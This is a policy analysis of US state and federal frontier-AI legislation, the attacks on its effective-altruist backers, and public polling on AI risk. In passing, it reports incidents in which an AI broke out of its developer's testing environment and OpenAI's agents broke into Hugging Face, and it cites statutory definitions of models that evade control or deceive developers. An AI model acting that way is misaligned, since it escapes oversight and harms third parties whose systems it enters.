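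The White House followed with a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, and lobbyists turned back to the lawmakers who would have to carry it out or block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House in May was still that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and overriding most state AI laws. That month, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the government vet AI models before release. The signatories included Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution about advanced AI.

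Blackburn's position has changed the most. She has been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with child safety legislation, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Her aims are the same as in 2025, when she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. If the White House gives her enough of what she wants, AI safety advocates could lose the support of the senator whose change of mind saved state AI laws in 2025, regardless of her views on effective altruism.

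Such a package would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support. The House draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte shows that some Democrats will consider a trade. Advocates would then have to persuade senators to protect catastrophic-risk rules on the rules' own merits, which the 2025 coalition never had to do.

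## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate dropped the moratorium, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first state law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It was the kind of law that AI safety advocates most wanted and that the moratorium would have blocked. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same author and two of the same three sponsors. Opponents of SB 1047 had heavily emphasized its links to effective altruism, so comparing the two California bills is one of the better ways to judge how much such attacks matter.

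### The attack on SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down and submit to outside audits, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the bill dealt mainly with how companies develop AI models, while other state bills dealt with what the models produce, such as misinformation.

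In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and they often help write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, which together issued the statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action. The first two had EA ties.

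Opponents of SB 1047 pointed to its supporters' ties to EA. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with EA ties by writing "EA just doing EA things". In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, claimed that the Center had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed it. He also pointed out that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the new law. Hendrycks said he would divest.

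Ball traced Wiener's relationship with effective altruists back to housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, and one of them sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. This shows that Wiener and the movement shared allies, but not that the money shaped his views on AI. Ball, an opponent of the movement, was complaining that it had too much access, but he conceded that after ChatGPT came out, legislators turned to groups with EA ties because "they were the only ones who showed up".

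Most of the arguments against SB 1047 did not rely on effective altruism. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed the bill. Critics told Goldman that its language was vague, that developers might be liable for what customers did with their models, and that it would hurt open-source projects. A researcher at Hugging Face sympathised with the bill's aim but thought it misunderstood who trains large models. Not everyone with EA ties supported it either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June 2024 that such regulation was premature, though Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that his company was cautiously in favour by September. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

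The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, before the fight over it peaked. Despite the attacks on the movement, lawmakers sent the bill to Newsom at the end of the summer.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) did not mention effective altruism in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI models can do.

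Newsom's stated reasons for the 2024 veto can't all be taken at face value, because he later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. If a size threshold gave the public false security in 2024, it should have done so in 2025 too. His complaint about strict standards fits his later behaviour better, since SB 53 sets hardly any. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says he simply gave in to industry pressure. He was unlikely to call the sponsors cranks in an official message, but nothing he did the following year suggests that he thought they were.

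### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it, according to the enacted text reproduced by the policy database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

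A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster for researchers.

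SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Under SB 53, a company that finds its new model could give such help has to disclose a summary of what it found and follow the framework it wrote itself. The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

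Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally confidential.

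Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Senate's list of supporters included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for AI Policy. A critic could easily have found EA ties in the list, but it also included the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. The Center for AI Safety, which Ball had attacked most, was neither a sponsor nor on the list.

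### Why the second bill became law

The effective altruism label alone cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, because many backers of both bills had EA ties. It may explain part of the difference, since the Center for AI Safety, the most conspicuous target, was absent the second time. Three other changes seem more important.

SB 53's duties were much lighter, and Ball's reaction shows how much that mattered. In August 2025 he wrote that the bill's drafters had shown "respect for technical reality" and some "legislative restraint", according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. He told Transformer that he was about 75 per cent confident it would become law. Encode was still a sponsor, so Ball, who had written the longest attack on SB 1047 as an effective altruist project, evidently did not object to working from a draft that effective altruists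 had helped to produce once the duties were lighter.

Newsom also had a June 2025 report from an expert working group he had convened after the veto. The group was led by Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. The report did not endorse any bill, but it recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also said evidence was growing for risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Advocates with EA ties had been saying the same for years, and they could now cite a report Li had co-led. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented the law as a response to the report and to the federal government's failure to act.

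The companies had also softened their opposition. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and most of the industry's executives stayed neutral, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last big round of cuts. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the law "a positive step" once Newsom had signed it. But the state Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups stayed opposed, and some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

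Nobody can say how much each change contributed, since the lighter duties followed the report and helped win over the companies. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Li would still have opposed a bill that had SB 1047's duties and no connection to effective altruism.

### New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she responded by proposing to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53, and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in.

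Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, reduced the penalties. They also defined large developers by revenue above $500 million rather than by computing costs, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

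From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will assess the companies and can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The RAISE Act provides less evidence about EA ties than SB 53 does. New York has no equivalent of California's formal outside sponsors, so it is harder to tell what groups with EA ties contributed. Hochul said her complaint was about drafting, and companies already subject to California's law had an obvious reason to want the same wording in New York.

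Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the audits start a year later, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the state House had passed the bill unanimously, so Republicans voted for it too. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while trade groups criticised it, according to the news aggregator Particle News in *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

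### Were the concessions a hidden price?

Advocates' EA ties might have led to weaker laws. If companies and governors demanded more cuts from sponsors with such ties than they would have from anyone else with the same bill, the ties hurt the advocates, even though the bill passed and nobody lost a meeting.

Legislators mostly removed parts of SB 53 that would have cost companies money or exposed them to punishment, which any business lobby would want. The cuts do not look like a purge of effective altruists' ideas, which would presumably have started with loss of control, the danger most closely associated with them. The law still counts a model that evades control as a catastrophic risk, and companies must report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases such a risk. Legislators did weaken one provision on loss of control, so an incident is now reportable only if somebody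 is hurt or killed. The return of audits in Illinois also suggests that officials had not rejected them because of who first proposed the idea.

The amendments would not show concessions made before the bill was written, though. The sponsors of SB 53 may have asked for less because of the fight over SB 1047 in 2024. The Center for AI Safety may have stayed off the list of sponsors to spare the bill more attacks, or because it had other priorities.

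Early drafts and messages between the sponsors could show whether they gave up provisions for fear of the EA label. Lobbyists' letters could show whether opponents used it in private after they had stopped using it in public. A comparison with other technology bills would also help. If, for example, bills without EA-tied sponsors typically lost four of their ten main provisions before signature, and equally costly bills with such sponsors lost seven, the three extra provisions would be a rough estimate of the effect of those ties. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

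### How far the states resemble Washington

Democrats governed all three states, and Wiener was an unusually committed ally who introduced a second bill after the first failed. He also lived among the people he listened to. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, cites a New York Times report that he got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. A senator from Alabama is unlikely to meet many effective altruists socially and may know them only from the news.

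Ball drew a similar contrast in 2024, in Washington's favor. He thought Congress had heard from a wide range of experts and calmed down, while Sacramento, under one-party control, had listened to the Center for AI Safety. He exaggerated how uniform opinion was in Sacramento, given how hard Californians fought over the bill. But if he was right that rival experts and lobbies are heard more in Congress, groups with EA ties are easier to replace there and so have more to lose from the EA label.

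Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all California Democrats in Congress, opposed SB 1047. Khanna did so even though he had been open to licensing AI the year before. Ball does not quote any of them blaming effective altruism, though he would have had good reason to if they had.

Company support probably matters as much in Washington as in the states, and lighter duties should help win it there too. Party incentives differ more between Washington and the states. State Republicans did vote for these laws, and every California senator who voted on SB 53 in May 2025 supported it, including the Republicans Roger Niello and Shannon Grove. By September the bill had become milder, but eight senators voted against the final version, which passed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Those eight were in the minority and could not have stopped the bill, whereas a minority in the US Senate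 can filibuster.

All three governors had also signed before the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruists in September 2026. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws. A Democratic governor loses little by defying Trump and may gain votes, which is seldom true of a Republican in Congress.

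## Bipartisan frontier AI bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI by 1 December 2026, although Democrats and Republicans had jointly proposed several. Some Republicans sponsored these bills while the president's allies were attacking effective altruists. People who think EA ties did little harm can cite the Republican sponsorship, but it is weak evidence until a bill advances.

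### How much an introduced bill proves

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills never get a vote. Members had introduced dozens on AI alone by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Sponsoring a bill takes some staff time and lets the member put out a press release. A member who expects the bill to fail has little reason to worry about who helped write it.

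Later stages are better evidence because more people have to commit themselves. A hearing takes up some of a committee's limited time. At a markup, the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to send it on. Party leaders must then find time for a floor vote, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. If a committee of 28 approves a bill that a group with EA ties helped write, at least 15 members have either tolerated the association or failed to notice it. A bill with a lone sponsor shows this for only one member.

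None of the main bipartisan proposals of 2025 and 2026 appears to have reached a markup.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | Introduced; expired in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced; in committee |
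| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill (2026) | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Draft, still private in mid-September |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced; in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced; in committee |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline |

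Congress can move faster than it has on the frontier AI bills. In July 2026, the week the FRONTIER Act reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the committee voted 52–0 for a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). But that bill required much less than the frontier bills would. It only told state regulators to consider a standard, and its Republican sponsor stressed that it imposed no federal mandate.

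### The Senate bills

Mitt Romney of Utah introduced the earliest of these bills in December 2024, weeks before he retired. His co-sponsors were the Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether frontier models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It expired when Congress's term ended in January 2025.

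Romney said in 2023 that testimony by RAND's Jeff Alstott, who has an EA tie, had frightened him. Nobody has shown that the testimony led to Romney's bill. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy also said that an unnamed office had accepted his group's edits giving a safety office more power. Those edits would fit Romney's bill, but they could fit others too. Romney was also about to retire, so he had little to fear from a story about his advisers.

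Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill on 29 September 2025, the day Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It would require developers above a set computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover risks including loss of control. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is $1 million.

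Both sponsors had dealt with people who had EA ties. Blumenthal's office hosted a Horizon fellow in 2023, and the two senators invited Helen Toner to testify in 2024. No public evidence shows that a fellow worked on the 2025 bill, and Hawley had his own long-standing quarrel with large technology companies. In September 2026 he presented the bill as a modest step. He said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

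The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Cruz had spent much of 2024 attacking groups funded by Open Philanthropy, so he may distrust a bill that such groups like. He also tried to stop states from regulating AI, and would probably not have advanced a mandatory testing bill whoever supported it.

Yet Cruz was working on a frontier bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as saying it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold's sources thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. It also had the strongest legislative record behind it of any bill on the list, because Thune and Klobuchar had got a similar bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the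 previous Congress.

Cruz's involvement shows that a politician can dislike the groups and still share some of their concerns. This is better news for AI safety as a cause than for its advocates, because Cruz could write a law on biological threats without meeting them. Gold reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on the draft, but she does not name the groups, so it is unclear whether any had EA ties.

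By mid-September the bill's prospects looked worse. Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and wanted independent testing and strong federal standards. None of the three blamed effective altruism, according to Roll Call.

Bernie Sanders proposed a much stricter bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, and both versions went to committee.

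### Obernolte, from critic of licensing to author

In 2024, Jay Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" and joked about evil robots. He has since put his name to more frontier AI proposals than any other Republican, starting with milder measures. In May 2025 he proposed protections for AI whistleblowers, and in April 2026 he and Ted Lieu combined more than 20 earlier proposals on research, standards and government use of AI.

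The Great American AI Act followed in June. Its frontier section would require transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a system of independent verifiers, and it would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption before persuading Lori Trahan, according to LawAI. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. Obernolte may therefore have accepted frontier rules partly to win Democratic support for preemption.

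The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation ran its advertisements against Trahan, and Leicht wondered how many possible co-sponsors such campaigns had scared away. A safety group was thus making it harder for a Republican to pass frontier rules because of a real disagreement over state laws.

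On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to justify its order at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one, and the developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

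This is a considerable power for a critic of licensing to propose, but it differs from licensing, which would make a company wait for government approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could proceed unless the government showed that the danger was imminent. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through the Act, so it would limit the executive as well as the companies. Obernolte has changed his position considerably on whether catastrophic risk deserves a law, but much less on how far government should control development.

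The change seems to be due more to events than to advocates. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, justified it by citing that week's news that an AI had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the midterms. The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Under Trahan's version of 19 November, federal rules would override only weaker state laws, so Ohio, for example, could require an audit every six months even if the Act required one only every year. Her version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame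 and colleagues, 2026).

If he stays, he will have accepted frontier rules without the preemption he spent months pursuing. His departure would probably mean that preemption mattered more to him than the rules, though he might also object to the new audits.

### Lieu's kill switch and the Anthropic charge

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover models that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

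The bill might not have covered the incident that made it famous, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress.

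Americans for Responsible Innovation supported this bill (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). The Stanford Review made the most explicit attempt to discredit the July bills through EA ties. It described both bills as part of a premeditated campaign and reported that Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Obernolte's. Companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so the money presumably came from employees or a political committee.

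The newspaper also wrote that Lieu drafted his bill in direct response to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. But the text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July. Members often keep a draft ready until the news makes people care about the issue, so the earlier date isn't necessarily suspicious.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November, is a better guide to what the company wanted. Commerce would be the only department allowed to try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lieu's bill would let a different department order a shutdown itself, which is hard to see as a favour to Anthropic. Obernolte's bill is closer to Anthropic's draft, including on preemption,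 but it was public first, so Anthropic may have borrowed from it.

### Republicans who signed on after September

Hawley introduced his bill two months before David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran introduced theirs after Sacks's attack but before the White House campaign widened in September 2026. The Republican commitments made in November are therefore the most informative, because anyone who signed on then knew what the president's allies might say.

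Celeste Maloy of Utah is the clearest case. On 19 November she and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations, and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave Utah free to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That month, Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members.

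These Republicans evidently thought they could talk about catastrophic AI risk and survive politically. Their party had just lost both chambers in an election in which AI was an issue, so they also had more reason to look concerned. None of them had to defend effective altruism to do it. Their position conflicted only partly with the White House's, since Trump had ordered voluntary reviews of new frontier models in the spring while ruling out mandatory licences.

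The Republicans who could schedule votes were less willing. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had warned about losing to China, said in September that the companies "can self-police". Trump's talk of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" was closer to the attack on effective altruists. But Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium on state laws, rejected the word "hoax".

Johnson's position on chips makes it less likely that EA ties held him back. By the end of November, he and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Johnson could support these limits despite their popularity with effective altruists because they targeted China and a scandal at Nvidia had given both parties a reason to act.

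Any frontier AI bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republicans who sign on again will be better evidence that ties to effective altruism have not cost advocates support than those who signed on in July, because they will have seen the campaign against effective altruists.

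## What polls show about AI regulation and about effective altruism

Republicans who sponsor a frontier AI bill have many voters on their side. Polls in 2026 repeatedly found that most Americans were worried about AI and that most wanted the government to do more about it. But very few Americans could have explained what effective altruism was, at least before the Trump administration began attacking it. Support for regulating AI is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks of the movement. Neither that support nor the public's view of the movement is direct evidence of whom officials will agree to meet.

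### More rules and a slower pace

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans (*AI Topline*). The margin of error was 3.5 points for the full sample and wider for Republicans alone, so Republicans may have been evenly split. However, an October poll of over 2,500 people by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos also found that majorities of both parties thought Washington was doing too little, according to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported a similar result from a University of Southern California survey.

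A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the reason Republican leaders most often give for resisting new rules.

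Support for pausing AI development depends on the other options a poll offers. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults that week, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Politico's results list no slowdown option, so people who wanted one probably had to choose between a pause, continuing and "don't know". A senator who saw only Politico's poll could easily overestimate support for Bernie Sanders's bill.

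Advocates paid for some of the polls they cite. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Half thought it very likely that such AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that makes it easier to agree. But the institute's results are close to those of pollsters with no stake in the matter. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

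Another advocacy group, Guardrails Action, worked with the progressive pollster Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from political committees backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). The group presented this as a warning to candidates who side with the industry. But Anthropic is also an AI company, and voters who dislike AI money may not make an exception for candidates who want strict safety rules.

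### How many people fear extinction

Politico's best-known finding was that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The summary is accurate, but many of those people may think this outcome unlikely.

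Other polls in 2026 produced very different figures, mostly because they asked different questions. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports the results of the ABC poll, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports those of a poll for the magazine The Argument. The Democratic pollster David Shor posted his figures online, where thezvi found them.

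| Poll | Date and sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | They were concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Shor, in thezvi | Autumn; voters | It was very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | There was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
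| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October; over 2,500 adults | There was a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Humanity would likely go extinct because of AI | 27% |

A person who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could reasonably be counted in the first three rows but not the last two. About a third of Americans seem to think extinction is a serious prospect, and another third think it likely enough to worry about. Even in the ABC poll, extinction ranked well below other dangers. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

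### How little it affects their votes

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and did rank it there. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not expect it to cause extinction. They were presumably thinking about jobs, data centres or their children.

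The headline on Jain's piece describes the 25 per cent as people who "don't care", which is probably unfair. Someone may expect a catastrophe but doubt that her congressman can prevent it, or think it is a long way off and worry more about this month's rent. Either way, the congressman has little reason to fear losing her vote over AI.

That poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Shor later found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, but politicians often campaign on crime, so an issue with a middling rank can still be useful to them. Shor also found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk from China, so the administration's main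 argument may be less persuasive to voters than to officials.

### Did the campaign against effective altruism backfire?

Forlini wrote in Fortune that hostility to AI "seems to have grown" since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism, and cited Politico's 63 per cent. But one poll cannot show a rise, and this one came too early to measure the campaign's effect. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax on 14 September, the second day of Politico's fieldwork, and Scribner reported the officials' attacks on the movement on the third day. Many respondents had probably answered before they heard of either.

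Worry about AI was also widespread long before the campaign. In May 2023, 61 per cent of 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason. That July, 72 per cent of 1,001 people surveyed by YouGov wanted to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which favours strict regulation, commissioned that survey. By March 2026, only 26 per cent of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent viewed it negatively, according to an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). In June, The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), written for Christian conservative readers, cited a Pew poll in which only 16 per cent expected AI's effects to be positive.

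Shor's figures are better evidence that something changed in September, but people had other new reasons to think about AI, including Coxon's resignation and the AI executives' calls for slower development. Even if the campaign reassured some people, these warnings could have alarmed many more.

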